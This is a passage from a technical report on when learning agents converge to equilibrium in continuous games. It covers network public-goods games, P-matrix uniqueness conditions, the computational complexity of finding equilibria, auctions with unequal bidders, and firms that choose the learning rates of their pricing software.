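Near the equal equilibrium, each round of gradient play multiplies the error in the agents' total by $1 - 3\eta$ and the difference between them by $1 + \eta$, so the total settles while the difference grows. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at $(0.34, 0.33)$, agent 2 reaches zero in round 45, and agent 1 then rises towards 1. Whichever agent starts with more ends up the only active one. Play reaches $(1/3, 1/3)$ only if the agents start exactly equal, and even then a tiny disturbance would drive them away. With payoffs $u_i = x_i - \tfrac12x_i^2 - 2x_ix_j$, the active agent earns 0.5 and the other earns nothing, while at the equal equilibrium each would earn about 0.06.

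### The lowest eigenvalue of a network

Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, generalise this example to any number of agents on a network. Agent $i$ wants one unit in total, and each unit from a neighbour counts as $k$ units of its own:

$$F_i(x) = x_i + k\sum_j G_{ij}x_j - 1,$$

where $G_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. Links run both ways, so $G$ is symmetric and the game has a potential function,

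$$\Phi(x) = \sum_i x_i - \tfrac12\, x\cdot(I + kG)x.$$

The equilibria are the points where no agent can raise $\Phi$ by changing its own action. $\Phi$ is strictly concave exactly when $|\lambda_{\min}(G)| < 1/k$, which is the earlier lowest-eigenvalue condition for this game, and the game then has one equilibrium.

If $|\lambda_{\min}(G)| > 1/k$, then $\Phi$ curves upward in some direction, so it can't have a maximum at which everyone is active. Every stable equilibrium therefore has at least one agent at zero. Bramoullé and colleagues test a particular equilibrium by applying the same condition to $G_A$, the network of links among active agents. If every inactive agent would strictly lose by becoming active, the equilibrium is stable exactly when $|\lambda_{\min}(G_A)| < 1/k$. In the two-agent game with $k = 2$, $|\lambda_{\min}(G)| = 1 > 1/2$, so the equal equilibrium is unstable. At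 $(1, 0)$ the active agent has no active neighbours, so $\lambda_{\min}(G_A) = 0$ and the equilibrium is stable.

Stability here is local, meaning that agents who continuously adjust towards their best responses return to the equilibrium after a small enough disturbance. Uniqueness is global, since it covers all lists of actions.

Two networks of six agents, each with three neighbours, show why the arrangement of the links matters. In the first, the agents form two groups of three, and each agent is linked to everyone in the other group but to nobody in its own. The lowest eigenvalue is $-3$. In the second, each group is fully linked, and each agent has one link to the other group. The lowest eigenvalue is $-2$. At $k = 0.4$, the second network has one equilibrium, in which everyone plays about 0.45. The first also has that equilibrium, but it is unstable, and in its stable equilibria, one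 group plays 1 and the other plays 0.

When all agents have the same number of neighbours, as in these networks, the condition is both necessary and sufficient for uniqueness. In other networks, a game may have only one equilibrium even if it fails the test. For example, a central agent linked to three others has $\lambda_{\min} = -\sqrt3$, so the test guarantees uniqueness only for $k$ below about 0.58, but the equilibrium is unique for every $k < 1$.

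Bramoullé and colleagues apply the theorem to firms that can learn from their neighbours' experiments instead of running their own. If links are mostly local, there can be stable clusters in which every firm experiments. With many long-distance links as well, all stable equilibria have only a few experimenters.

### Potential games and strategic complements

In the game with three equilibria, learning still settles down, because the agents in effect climb one function. Suppose gradient play moves from $x$ to $x + s$. The projection rule implies that $-F(x)\cdot s \ge \|s\|^2/\eta$, and the Lipschitz constant limits how far $\Phi$ can fall short of its slope. Together they give

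$$\Phi(x + s) - \Phi(x) \ge \Big(\frac1\eta - \frac L2\Big)\|s\|^2.$$

With any step size below $2/L$, $\Phi$ therefore rises in every round until play stops, so play can't cycle. If the actions stay bounded and the equilibria are isolated, play converges to an equilibrium from any starting point. But each stable equilibrium attracts play only from its own region, so the equilibrium reached depends on the starting point.

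*Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (Bervoets, Bravo and Faure, 2020) proves similar results for agents that see only their payoffs. Each agent randomly shifts its action slightly up or down and compares its payoff with the previous one. It then moves its action in the direction of higher payoff, by an amount proportional to both the change in payoff and its current action. In a potential game with isolated resting points, the agents converge to an equilibrium with probability 1, provided the actions stay bounded and a few technical conditions hold.

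The theorem can rule out convergence to unstable equilibria only if the network of influences doesn't split into two groups with links only between them. The two-agent game does split this way. At $(1/3, 1/3)$, each agent's payoff changes mainly because of the other's random nudge, and to first order the resulting updates raise both actions or lower both. The agents would escape by moving their actions in opposite directions, but the noise barely pushes them that way. They may still escape, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

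Convergence is also common with **strategic complements**, where a higher action by one agent makes the others want to raise theirs. Suppose all agents start at zero and repeatedly choose their best responses. Actions can't fall in the first round, and higher actions lead to higher best responses, so they never fall in later rounds. If actions have an upper limit, they converge to the lowest equilibrium. If agents start at the upper limit, their actions fall to the highest equilibrium. The path from any other starting point stays between these two paths, so if there is only one equilibrium, best response converges to it from everywhere.

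Bervoets and colleagues prove that when actions are strategic complements and agents observe only their own payoffs, learning converges to a stable equilibrium with probability 1 from any positive start. They again exclude bipartite networks and paths that run off to infinity, and they assume that every agent gains by raising its action when all actions are zero. Which stable equilibrium the agents reach depends partly on chance.

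### Variationally stable equilibria

Learning can converge without a potential function or complements if the agents' combined slopes point back to one equilibrium. An equilibrium $x^*$ is **variationally stable** if

$$F(x)\cdot(x - x^*) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \ne x^* \text{ near } x^*.$$

An equilibrium is globally variationally stable if this inequality holds for every allowed $x$. The condition is weaker than the one Tatarenko and Kamgarpour use in place of strong monotonicity, because the left side only has to be positive. Bichler and colleagues report in their survey that a globally variationally stable equilibrium is the only equilibrium, and that a family of no-regret rules converges to it from any starting point. If the inequality holds only near the equilibrium, convergence is guaranteed only from nearby starting points. The inequality must be strict because the left side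 is always zero in the inspection game, which would satisfy a non-strict version.

In games with finitely many options, the variationally stable equilibria are exactly the strict ones, where every agent would do worse by switching, so no equilibrium in which agents randomise is variationally stable.

The survey's example of a local result is a contest for a prize worth 1. Agent 1 wins with probability $x_1^2/(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, and both agents pay their bids whether they win or not. Both bid 0.5 at equilibrium, and the condition holds within a distance of 1/3. Further out it can fail. At $(0.4, 0.05)$, both agents want to lower their bids, which takes them further from equilibrium at first. (The survey describes the game as concave, but an agent's payoff curves upward when its bid is below about 58% of its rival's. Bidding 0.5 is still an equilibrium, because no bid earns more than zero against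 it.)

Variational stability isn't necessary either. In another of the survey's games, $F_1 = x_1 + 4x_2$ and $F_2 = \tfrac12x_2 - x_1$, and actions can be negative. At $(1, -1)$ the inner product with $x - x^* = x$ is $-1.5$, and by scaling this point down we can find violations arbitrarily close to the equilibrium at zero. Yet gradient play with small steps spirals in. The reason is that Rosen's weights work for this game. With weight 1 for agent 1 and weight 4 for agent 2,

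$$x_1F_1 + 4x_2F_2 = x_1^2 + 2x_2^2,$$

which is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. The weighted squared distance $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$ therefore always falls, and convergence is global. (The survey uses a weight of 2 for agent 2, but the weighted distance then stops falling momentarily wherever $x_1 = -x_2$.)

### Auctions

In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder knows what the item is worth to it but not to others. Its strategy is a function from values to bids, so the equilibrium problem has infinitely many dimensions. Simple learning programs regularly find the equilibria of such auctions in simulations. Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues found in *Beyond Monotonicity* that monotonicity doesn't explain this, because neither the first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, nor the second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest losing bid, is monotone.

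In the second-price auction, the equilibrium satisfies the weak version of variational stability, with $\ge$ in place of $>$, which is enough for extragradient methods to converge. In the first-price auction, it doesn't satisfy even the weak version. For both auctions, the paper proves that among bid functions that rise at some minimum rate with the bidder's value, only the equilibrium solves the variational inequality. If gradient-based learners converge to such a function, it must be the equilibrium, but the result doesn't guarantee that they converge.

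A simple case shows why they might. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each bids a fixed fraction $b$ of its value. The slope of a bidder's expected payoff with respect to its own fraction is then

$$\frac{1 - 2b}{3b},$$

which is positive below one half and negative above it. Bidders who start with the same fraction therefore move towards bidding half their value, which is the equilibrium.

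Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*. For piecewise linear bid functions, they construct a function that decreases along every path of gradient learning. This proves that bidders reach the first-price equilibrium from any starting point within this class of bid functions. The proof is for learning in continuous time, so it doesn't give a safe step size.

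If values are fixed and bidders know them, convergence is less reliable. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First-Price Auctions* (2021) finds that, for a large class of no-regret rules in first-price auctions, whether play converges depends on how many bidders share the highest value.

Another explanation for the success of learning in auctions is that auctions are close to potential games. *Characterizing the convergence of game dynamics via potentialness* measures this closeness in games with finitely many options, and finds that it predicts well whether no-regret rules converge. First-price and second-price auctions are much closer to potential games than all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids. Closeness also tends to fall as the number of agents or options grows. This evidence comes from simulations and doesn't guarantee convergence in any particular auction.

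The convergence proofs for auctions with private values also assume that all bidders draw their values from the same distribution and use the same bid function, so they don't cover bidders who differ from one another.

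## Why unequal agents are hard to analyse

Many results on learning, including the auction proofs, assume interchangeable agents. As Bervoets and Makihara explain in *Public Goods in Networks*, agents can differ in their costs, tastes or wealth, or they can influence each other unequally, as when one town pollutes the river of a town downstream but not the reverse. In a linear problem $F(x) = Mx - a$, different costs or needs change the vector $a$, while unequal influence makes the matrix $M$ asymmetric. Two firms with different unit costs still play a potential game, because each firm's output lowers the other's price equally.

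### Different costs and needs

If a game between interchangeable agents has exactly one equilibrium, they must all take the same action there. Otherwise, swapping two agents' labels would give a second equilibrium. The problem then reduces to one equation in one unknown. With $n$ identical firms and a price of $10 - X$, each firm's output solves $(n+1)x = 9$ for any $n$. (When there are several equilibria, interchangeable agents can end up with unequal actions, as in the game with three equilibria.)

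With $n$ different agents there are $n$ unknowns and $2^n$ possible activity patterns, or 1,048,576 for $n = 20$. Knowing the matrix $M$ alone doesn't rule out any of them. For any pattern, we can choose positive actions $x_i$ for the active agents and positive values $w_i$ for the inactive agents, and set the other entries of $x$ and $w$ to zero. If $a = Mx - w$, then $x$ is an equilibrium with exactly that pattern.

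Some games have structure that reduces the number of cases to check. In a single market, for example, a firm produces only if its unit cost is below the price, so the active firms are always the cheapest ones. With twenty firms sorted by cost, there are only 21 possible sets of active firms to check. On a network there is usually no such order, because whether an agent is active depends on its own neighbours.

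Suppose three agents are arranged in a line. Each needs one unit of a good in total, and a unit provided by a direct neighbour counts as much as 0.6 units the agent provides itself. The two end agents provide one unit each, so the middle agent receives the equivalent of 1.2 units and provides nothing. Now suppose the middle agent's need grows while the end agents' needs stay at one unit.

| Middle agent's need | Who is active | Middle agent provides | Total | Change in total per extra unit of need |
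|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | The ends | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.2 to 1.67 | Everyone | 0 to 1.67 | 2 down to 1.67 | −0.71 |
| Above 1.67 | The middle agent | Its whole need | Its whole need | +1 |

In the middle row, each extra unit of need makes the middle agent provide about 3.57 more units. The two end agents each cut back by 0.6 times that amount, so total provision falls. The matrix is symmetric and the game is strongly monotone, so there is always exactly one equilibrium. Even so, the effect of a change in need switches sign whenever an agent becomes active or inactive.

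### What a P-matrix guarantees

A principal minor of $M$ is the determinant of the matrix left after deleting the rows and columns of some or none of the agents. If all the principal minors are positive, $M$ is a **P-matrix**. $M$ is a P-matrix if and only if the linear complementarity problem has exactly one solution for every vector $a$, by a 1958 theorem that *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (2025) restates.

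$M$ is a P-matrix exactly when, for every nonzero change $d$ in the actions, at least one agent has $d_i(Md)_i > 0$. Strong monotonicity is a stronger condition, since it requires the sum of these products over all agents to be positive. The P-matrix condition is still enough for uniqueness, because if $d$ were the difference between two equilibria, every agent's product would be zero or negative.

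*Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies the theorem to agents who contribute to a public good and may influence each other unequally. If $G_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ puts on agent $j$'s contribution, there is exactly one equilibrium for every possible set of needs if and only if $I + G$ is a P-matrix. Otherwise, there may still be exactly one equilibrium for particular needs. In an example from Bervoets and Makihara, there is one equilibrium when one agent's need is 0, three when it is 0.5, and one again when it is 2.

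Bervoets and Makihara also prove that if $I + G$ is a P-matrix, an active agent whose need rises always contributes more, even if other agents become active or inactive as a result. If $I + G$ is not a P-matrix, the agent may contribute less.

The proof is easy when everyone stays active. Let $N$ be the inverse of $M = I + G$. Then $x = Na$, so raising agent 1's need by $\beta$ raises its contribution by $\beta N_{11}$. The inverse of a P-matrix is also a P-matrix, so $N_{11}$ is positive. Now suppose the change makes agent 2 inactive, and call the new equilibrium $x'$. Since $Mx'$ equals the new needs plus $F(x')$,

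$$x_1' - x_1 = \beta N_{11} + F_2(x')\,N_{12}.$$

$F_2(x')$ is positive, but $N_{12}$ can have either sign, depending on the network. Every agent that changes status adds a similar term. The theorem shows that these terms never outweigh the first one.

Total contributions can fall when one agent becomes needier. If agent 1 becomes needier and no agent switches between active and inactive, the total changes by $\beta$ times the sum of agent 1's column in the inverse of the equilibrium matrix. This matrix leaves out the influence of others on inactive agents. In the three-agent line, the middle agent's column sum is $-0.71$, so the total falls when that agent becomes needier. If everyone is linked to everyone else and each agent weights all the others equally, no column sum is negative, so a needier agent does not lower the total.

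In a network with mutual links and equal needs, an agent has a negative column sum exactly when it strictly prefers to contribute nothing. Bervoets and Makihara conclude that if a policymaker raises a free-rider's need until it contributes, and nobody else stops contributing, the total contribution falls.

### Influence in one direction

As an earlier two-agent example showed, one-way influence can break monotonicity without harming uniqueness. The P-matrix condition covers such games, for example the one with

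$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All three principal minors equal 1, although $d \cdot Md = -2$ at $d = (1, -1)$.

Learning still converges here because agent 2 ignores agent 1 and goes straight to its own target, and agent 1 then adjusts to it. But if agent 2 starts one unit above its target and agent 1 starts at its equilibrium action, agent 1 moves up to 1.47 units away before returning, assuming neither action reaches zero. *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2021) proves that when influence never runs in a loop, agents who take turns playing their best responses always reach the unique equilibrium, however strong the influence is.

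Loops of unequal influence are harder to analyse because the game usually has no potential function. Some unequal influence can be removed by changing units. Suppose agent 1 counts agent 2's units at 0.8, and agent 2 counts agent 1's at 0.2. If we measure agent 1's action in units twice as large, both weights become 0.4, and neither the equilibria nor the best responses change. With three or more agents, rescaling works only if the product of the weights around every loop is the same in both directions. Bayer and colleagues show that a network has a quadratic potential for best responses exactly when this holds and the two weights on each link have the same sign. The Jacobian can also be symmetric when links are unequal, if the agents' sensitivities offset the difference, as in an example by Jin, Khalili and Liu in *Games on Networks with Community Structure*.

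No rescaling can repair a one-way ring. Let agent 2 affect agent 1, agent 3 affect agent 2, and agent 1 affect agent 3:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & b & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & b \\ b & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Within any pair of agents, influence runs only one way, so every principal minor for one or two agents equals 1. The full determinant is $1 + b^3$, because the product of the weights around the ring is $b^3$ in one direction and 0 in the other. All of these are positive, so $M$ is a P-matrix for every $b \ge 0$, and in the only equilibrium each agent plays $1/(1+b)$.

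The eigenvalues of $M$ determine whether gradient play reaches this equilibrium. They are

$$1 + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac b2 \pm \frac{\sqrt3}{2}\,b\,i.$$

A small error dies out if all the eigenvalues have positive real parts and the steps are small enough. When $b > 2$, two of them have negative real parts, and errors grow while rotating. When $b < 2$, the step size must be less than $(2-b)/(1 - b + b^2)$, which is 1 at $b = 1$ but only 0.037 at $b = 1.9$. Strong monotonicity also fails at $b = 2$, because the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is $1 - b/2$.

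At $b = 3$, the equilibrium is $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$. With very small steps, play that starts near the equilibrium, but not with all three actions equal, spirals outwards into a permanent cycle. When agent 1's action is large, agent 3's action drops to zero. Agent 2 then increases its action, which makes agent 1 reduce its own, and agent 3 becomes active again. Each action swings between 0 and about 0.6, and a full cycle takes about 2.6 units of time.

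If the influence is instead mutual, with weight $b/2$ between every pair, each agent is exposed to the same total influence as before, but the matrix is symmetric. A symmetric matrix is a P-matrix exactly when all its eigenvalues are positive, which is also the condition for gradient play to be stable when everyone is active. Uniqueness and stability are therefore both lost at $b = 2$. At $b = 3$ there are seven equilibria, one for each way of choosing at least one active agent. Only the three with a single active agent are stable, and gradient play almost always settles at one of them. In the one-way ring, by contrast, play never settles even though the equilibrium is unique.

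This takes at least three agents, because both eigenvalues of a two-agent P-matrix always have positive real parts. In a ring of four agents, the determinant is $1 - b^4$, so uniqueness fails as soon as $b$ reaches 1. When $b > 1$, there is one equilibrium where agents 1 and 3 each provide one unit and agents 2 and 4 provide nothing, and another where the roles are reversed.

Best response can fail to converge at a smaller $b$ than gradient play. Bayer and colleagues study the three-agent ring at $b = 1$, starting from $(1, 0, 0)$, with agents revising one at a time. If agents 2, 1 and 3 take turns in that order, play returns to $(1, 0, 0)$ after six revisions and repeats forever. Below $b = 1$, best response always converges.

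Another example is a parasite and its host. The host plays $x_1 = 1 + 2x_2$ to make up for the parasite's damage, and the parasite plays $x_2 = 1 - x_1/2$ because it can live off the host. If they take turns responding to each other from $(1, 0)$, they move to $(1, 0.5)$, $(2, 0.5)$, $(2, 0)$ and back to $(1, 0)$. But the game is strongly monotone with $\mu = 0.25$, so gradient play with small steps converges.

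### The cost of checking and computing

Checking one by one that every principal minor of a matrix is positive means computing more than a million determinants for 20 agents. If an $n \times n$ matrix is symmetric, it is enough to check that its eigenvalues are positive, which takes about $n^3$ operations. For asymmetric matrices, the problem is coNP-complete. A single minor that isn't positive proves that a matrix fails, but there is probably no short proof for every matrix that passes. *Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems* (Ma, Végh and Vladu, 2026) extends the hardness result to every class of matrices that contains all P-matrices (those whose principal minors are all positive) and whose members have no negative principal minors, so allowing some minors to be zero doesn't make the problem easier.

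Jin, Naghizadeh and Liu (2023), in *Structured Network Games*, reduce the computation by dividing the agents into groups. They build a small matrix with one row per group. Each diagonal entry is a lower bound on how strongly a group's own actions affect its incentives, and each other entry is the negative of the largest influence of one group on another. If this matrix and a similar matrix for each group are P-matrices, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

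For 100 groups of 100 agents, grouping cut the time for an eigenvalue version of the test, which requires a symmetric matrix, from 333 seconds to 7. The saving is far larger for the full P-matrix test. For 10 groups of 10 agents, the paper's estimate is about $10^6$ operations instead of $10^{35}$.

The grouped test can reject games that have a single equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, four agents encourage each other's actions. The own effect is 10 for agents 1 and 3, and 4 for agents 2 and 4. Agents 1 and 3 influence each other with strength 5. Agents 1 and 2, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4 influence each other with strength 1. The other pairs don't interact.

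Grouping agent 1 with agent 2 and agent 3 with agent 4 gives a small matrix with 3.84 on the diagonal and $-5$ elsewhere, which fails the test. The 3.84 comes mainly from the weaker agents, 2 and 4, and the 5 from the stronger ones, 1 and 3, so the test combines the worst features of different agents. Grouping agent 1 with agent 3, the two that influence each other most, and agent 2 with agent 4 gives a small matrix with 5 and 3 on the diagonal and $-1$ elsewhere, and the game passes. In three sets of random games in the paper, the grouped and ungrouped tests disagreed in 0.05% to 5.6% of cases.

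Even if we know that $M$ is a P-matrix, nobody has found a method that always computes the equilibrium in polynomial time. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (2026) calls this "a notorious open problem". For monotone problems, interior-point methods are fast. For other P-matrices, their running time depends on the handicap number $\kappa$, which measures how far $M$ is from monotone. It is the smallest $\kappa \ge 0$ for which

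$$(1 + 4\kappa)\sum_{\text{positive}} d_i(Md)_i \;+ \sum_{\text{negative}} d_i(Md)_i \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for all } d.$$

A monotone matrix has $\kappa = 0$. For the matrix with influence 4, the worst case is $d = (-2, 1)$, where the products are $-4$ and 1, so $1 + 4\kappa = 4$ and $\kappa = 0.75$. For more than three decades, the best bounds on the number of steps grew in proportion to $\kappa$. Ma and colleagues reduce this growth to the square root of $1 + \kappa$, using ordinary Newton steps and a better analysis. The new bound still isn't polynomial, because $\kappa$ can be exponentially large in the length of the input.

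When the matrix is not a P-matrix, computing an equilibrium can be hard even when one is sure to exist. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2021) studies agents who each want one unit in total and count each unit provided by certain others as their own. If all links in the network are mutual, we can always find an equilibrium by going through the agents in any order and letting each provide one unit unless a neighbour already does.

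This method can fail when links are one-way, because an agent that provides a unit may later turn out to benefit from another agent's unit. For example, the three-agent ring with $b = 1$ has no equilibrium in which every agent provides either 0 or 1. In its only equilibrium, every agent provides one half.

An equilibrium still exists on every directed network, but Papadimitriou and Peng prove that finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Finding an approximate equilibrium is also hard if the error must shrink like one over a polynomial in the number of agents. The proof starts from a two-player game and builds a network with one agent per option. Rescaling the amounts the agents provide at equilibrium gives the probabilities with which the two players choose their options. Lemke and Howson turned two-player games into complementarity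 problems, and by this proof, public goods problems can encode those games even when all weights are 0 or 1.

This also limits learning. If some simple rule took agents to equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds on every directed network, we could simulate it and solve all of these problems efficiently. Particular networks can still be easy. For example, if influence follows a river, we can start at the source and work downstream. Papadimitriou and Peng give an efficient approximation method for networks that are close to trees.

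When each agent either provides a good or doesn't, a directed network may have no equilibrium in which agents don't randomise, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. When agents can randomise, an equilibrium always exists but is PPAD-hard to find. *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* (2024) shows that approximate equilibria are also PPAD-hard to find, even if agents may use options that are worse than their best one by up to a fixed amount, for any amount below half the good's value.

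### Auctions with unequal bidders

First-price auctions are the classic case in which a formula disappears when agents differ. Suppose $n$ bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, and let $H(v)$ be the probability that a value is at most $v$. At equilibrium, a bidder with value $v$ bids

$$v - \frac{1}{H(v)^{n-1}}\int_0^v H(s)^{n-1}\,ds.$$

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is $\frac{n-1}{n}v$. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) proves that if identical bidders follow their payoff gradients, their largest bid error falls at least as fast as $e^{-ft}$, where $f$ is the lowest density of the value distribution.

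Now let two bidders have different distributions, $H_1$ and $H_2$, with densities $h_1$ and $h_2$. Let $\varphi_i(b)$ be the value at which bidder $i$ bids $b$. If bidder 1 has value $v$ and bids $b$, it earns $v - b$ with probability $H_2(\varphi_2(b))$. Setting the derivative of its expected payoff to zero gives

$$\varphi_2'(b) = \frac{H_2(\varphi_2(b))}{h_2(\varphi_2(b))\,\big(\varphi_1(b) - b\big)},$$

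and the same equation holds with the bidders swapped. If the bidders are identical, $\varphi_1 = \varphi_2$ and the single equation can be integrated. Otherwise, each bidder's equation contains the other's unknown function. Both bidders have the same highest bid, but its value is unknown until the equations are solved. At the lowest bids, both the top and the bottom of the fraction go to zero, which makes numerical solution delicate.

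A few special cases can still be solved. Suppose bidder 1's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and bidder 2's between 0 and 2. The solution is

$$\varphi_1(b) = \frac{2b}{1 + 0.75b^2}, \qquad \varphi_2(b) = \frac{2b}{1 - 0.75b^2},$$

and the highest bid is 2/3. At a value of 1, bidder 1 bids 0.67 but bidder 2 bids only 0.43, since it faces a weaker rival. As a result, the item can go to the bidder who values it less. Bidder 1 with a value of 0.95 outbids bidder 2 with a value of 1.5.

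For most distributions there is no such formula, so people use learning algorithms. The bid functions that an algorithm allows then affect the answer. If the two bidders could only bid a fixed fraction of their value, gradient learning would lead bidder 1 to bid half its value and bidder 2 to bid about 0.33 of its value. In the exact equilibrium, both bid about half their value when it is low. Bidder 1's fraction rises to two thirds at its highest value, and bidder 2's falls to one third.

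A more flexible approach puts values and bids on a grid and lets each bidder learn the probability of making each bid at each value. According to *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026), learning on such a grid converges to a set of strategies in which bidders randomise, and can't be expected to find one exact answer. The grid can also create extra equilibria, just as restricting the two firms to whole units did. The paper therefore studies how this set changes as the grid becomes finer.

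### Bounds, near-potential games and continuation

Even without a formula or a potential function, we can bound how far the differences between agents move the equilibrium. If the game is strongly monotone, we can replace the agents with identical average ones and solve the single equation. By the earlier result, the original equilibrium differs from this solution by at most the change in incentives divided by $\mu$. In a single market this bound can be exact, as it was when one firm's unit cost rose by 0.1 and the other's fell by 0.1.

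The bound can be loose on networks. In the three-agent line, $\mu$ is about 0.15, so the bound on how far an extra unit of need can move the equilibrium is 6.6, while the largest actual movement is about 4.7.

*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) compares a game with finitely many options to the nearest potential game, which can be found by convex optimization. The distance between the two games, $\delta$, is the largest difference, over every possible switch by one player, between that player's gains in the two games. If players take turns improving their payoffs, play ends up among outcomes where nobody can gain more than $\delta h$ by switching, where $h$ is the number of possible outcomes.

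The quantity $\delta h$ comes from adding up the gains around a cycle of improvements. Each gain is at most $\delta$ larger than the change in the potential, and the potential returns to its starting value after a full cycle. The gains therefore add up to at most $\delta$ times the cycle's length, which is at most $h$ if no outcome repeats.

With 20 players and two options each, $h$ is over a million, so the guarantee is weak unless $\delta$ is tiny. Closeness to a game that merely happens to converge gives no guarantee. Candogan and colleagues give two games whose payoffs differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Improving players converge to the equilibrium in one game but cycle in the other, with gains of up to 2 along the way.

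*Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, by Plank and Zhang (2026), gets a more useful bound for a class of games in which each player steers a randomly moving state, such as a position or an opinion. The paper works with an **alpha-potential** game, where a player's gain from any switch matches the change in a common function up to an error $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is proportional to

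$$C = \max_i \sum_{j \ne i} \big|Q_{ij} - Q_{ji}\big|,$$

where $Q_{ij}$ measures how strongly player $j$'s state affects player $i$'s cost through its interaction with player $i$'s own state. If all pairs influence each other equally, $C = 0$ and independent gradient learners reach an equilibrium at a geometric rate. Otherwise, they reach an approximate equilibrium at a geometric rate, with an error proportional to $C$. This constant doesn't grow with the number of possible outcomes, and in some large networks it shrinks as more players join. The result requires the common function to be convex, which also excludes games whose symmetrised version has many separate equilibria.

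Numerical continuation computes an equilibrium instead of a bound. It starts from an easily solved game, such as one with identical agents, and changes it in small steps into the game of interest, using each solution as the starting guess for the next. Interior-point methods similarly follow the solution of the relaxed condition $x_iF_i = \rho$ as $\rho$ decreases to zero.

The method can miss the point where learning stops converging. In the three-agent ring, this happens at $b = 2$, but the equilibrium moves smoothly along $1/(1+b)$ as we gradually increase $b$ from 0 to 3.

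If $b$ stays at 3 and agent 3's need rises from 1 to 4, its contribution at first rises by only 0.036 per unit of extra need. When the need reaches 3.33, agent 2 stops contributing, and from then on agent 3's contribution rises one for one. At a need of 4, the equilibrium is $(1, 0, 1)$. Without agent 2, the loop is broken and gradient play now returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, so unequal needs have made this game easier to learn. To detect such changes, a solver has to check which agents are active at each step and compute the eigenvalues of their part of the Jacobian.

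## When the strategic choice is how to learn

So far, this report has treated each agent's learning rule as given. But companies that leave pricing or bidding to software choose its settings, and can do so to gain an advantage. Chasnov and colleagues found that the path to equilibrium tends to favour the slower learner, which suggests that a company might benefit from making its software learn more slowly.

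### Two firms that choose their learning rates

Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study two firms that sell the same product. Each firm's software sets either a high price or a low one. In their numerical example, a firm's profit is

| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | 8 | −3 |
| Own price is low | 9 | −1 |

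This is a prisoner's dilemma. The low price always pays more, but both firms do better if both keep the high price.

Let $x_i$ be the probability that firm $i$'s software sets the high price. Firm 1's expected profit is $-1 - 2x_1 + 10x_2 + x_1x_2$, so

$$F_1(x) = 2 - x_2, \qquad F_2(x) = 2 - x_1.$$

The software uses projected gradient play in continuous time. Each $x_i$ falls at the rate $\tfrac12\gamma_iF_i(x)$ until it reaches zero. (The half appears because a firm's action is really two probabilities that sum to one, and the projection splits each step between them.) The owner of firm $i$ chooses the learning rate $\gamma_i > 0$ once, before play starts, to maximise discounted profit along the whole path:

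$$V_i(\gamma_1, \gamma_2) = r\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,u_i(x(t))\,dt,$$

where $r$ is the discount rate.

Prices always end at the competitive level, because both entries of $F$ are at least 1 whatever the firms do. Starting from $x_i = 0.9$, firm $i$ reaches the low price by time $1.8/\gamma_i$ at the latest. This convergence comes from dominance and not from strong monotonicity. The Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and $-1$ elsewhere, so if both firms raise $x_i$ by the same amount, the inner product in the monotonicity condition is negative. The game does satisfy the weaker inequality that Tatarenko and Kamgarpour use, with constant 1, because

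$$F(x)\cdot x - \|x\|^2 = (x_1 + x_2)(2 - x_1 - x_2) \ge 0.$$

The rates therefore can't change where prices end up. They change how long prices stay high, and who profits in the meantime.

### Why the best rate depends on the game

With general payoffs, $F_1 = \kappa + \delta x_2$, where $\kappa$ is the gain from pricing low against a low-price rival and $\kappa + \delta$ is the gain from undercutting a high-price rival. Both gains are positive. Learning faster benefits firm 1 directly, because it reaches the more profitable price sooner. It also speeds up or slows down firm 2, depending on the sign of $\delta$.

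If $\delta > 0$, the two high-price probabilities are strategic substitutes. If the $-3$ in the example were $-1.5$, for instance, $F_2$ would be $0.5 + 0.5x_1$. When firm 1 cuts its price, firm 2 then has less to gain from cutting its own, so firm 2 slows down and stays exploitable for longer. Learning faster therefore benefits firm 1 both directly and through its effect on firm 2. The same holds for firm 2, so each owner always wants a higher rate. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that the game in rates then has no equilibrium. There is also no equilibrium at $\delta = 0$, where firm 1's speed has no effect on firm 2. If rates have an upper limit, both owners choose the limit.

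If $\delta < 0$, as in the example, where $F_2 = 2 - x_1$, the probabilities are strategic complements. When firm 1 cuts its price, firm 2 cuts faster too, and firm 1 loses the profit it was making while its rival's price was high. The owner has to weigh this loss against the direct gain.

The authors start the example at $x = (0.9, 0.9)$ with $r = 1$. If firm 2's rate is 1, firm 1's best reply is a rate of about 0.908. The two best-reply curves cross where both rates are about 0.479. Solving the equations of motion gives firm 1's discounted profits:

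| Firm 1's rate | Firm 2's rate | Firm 1's discounted profit |
|---|---|---|
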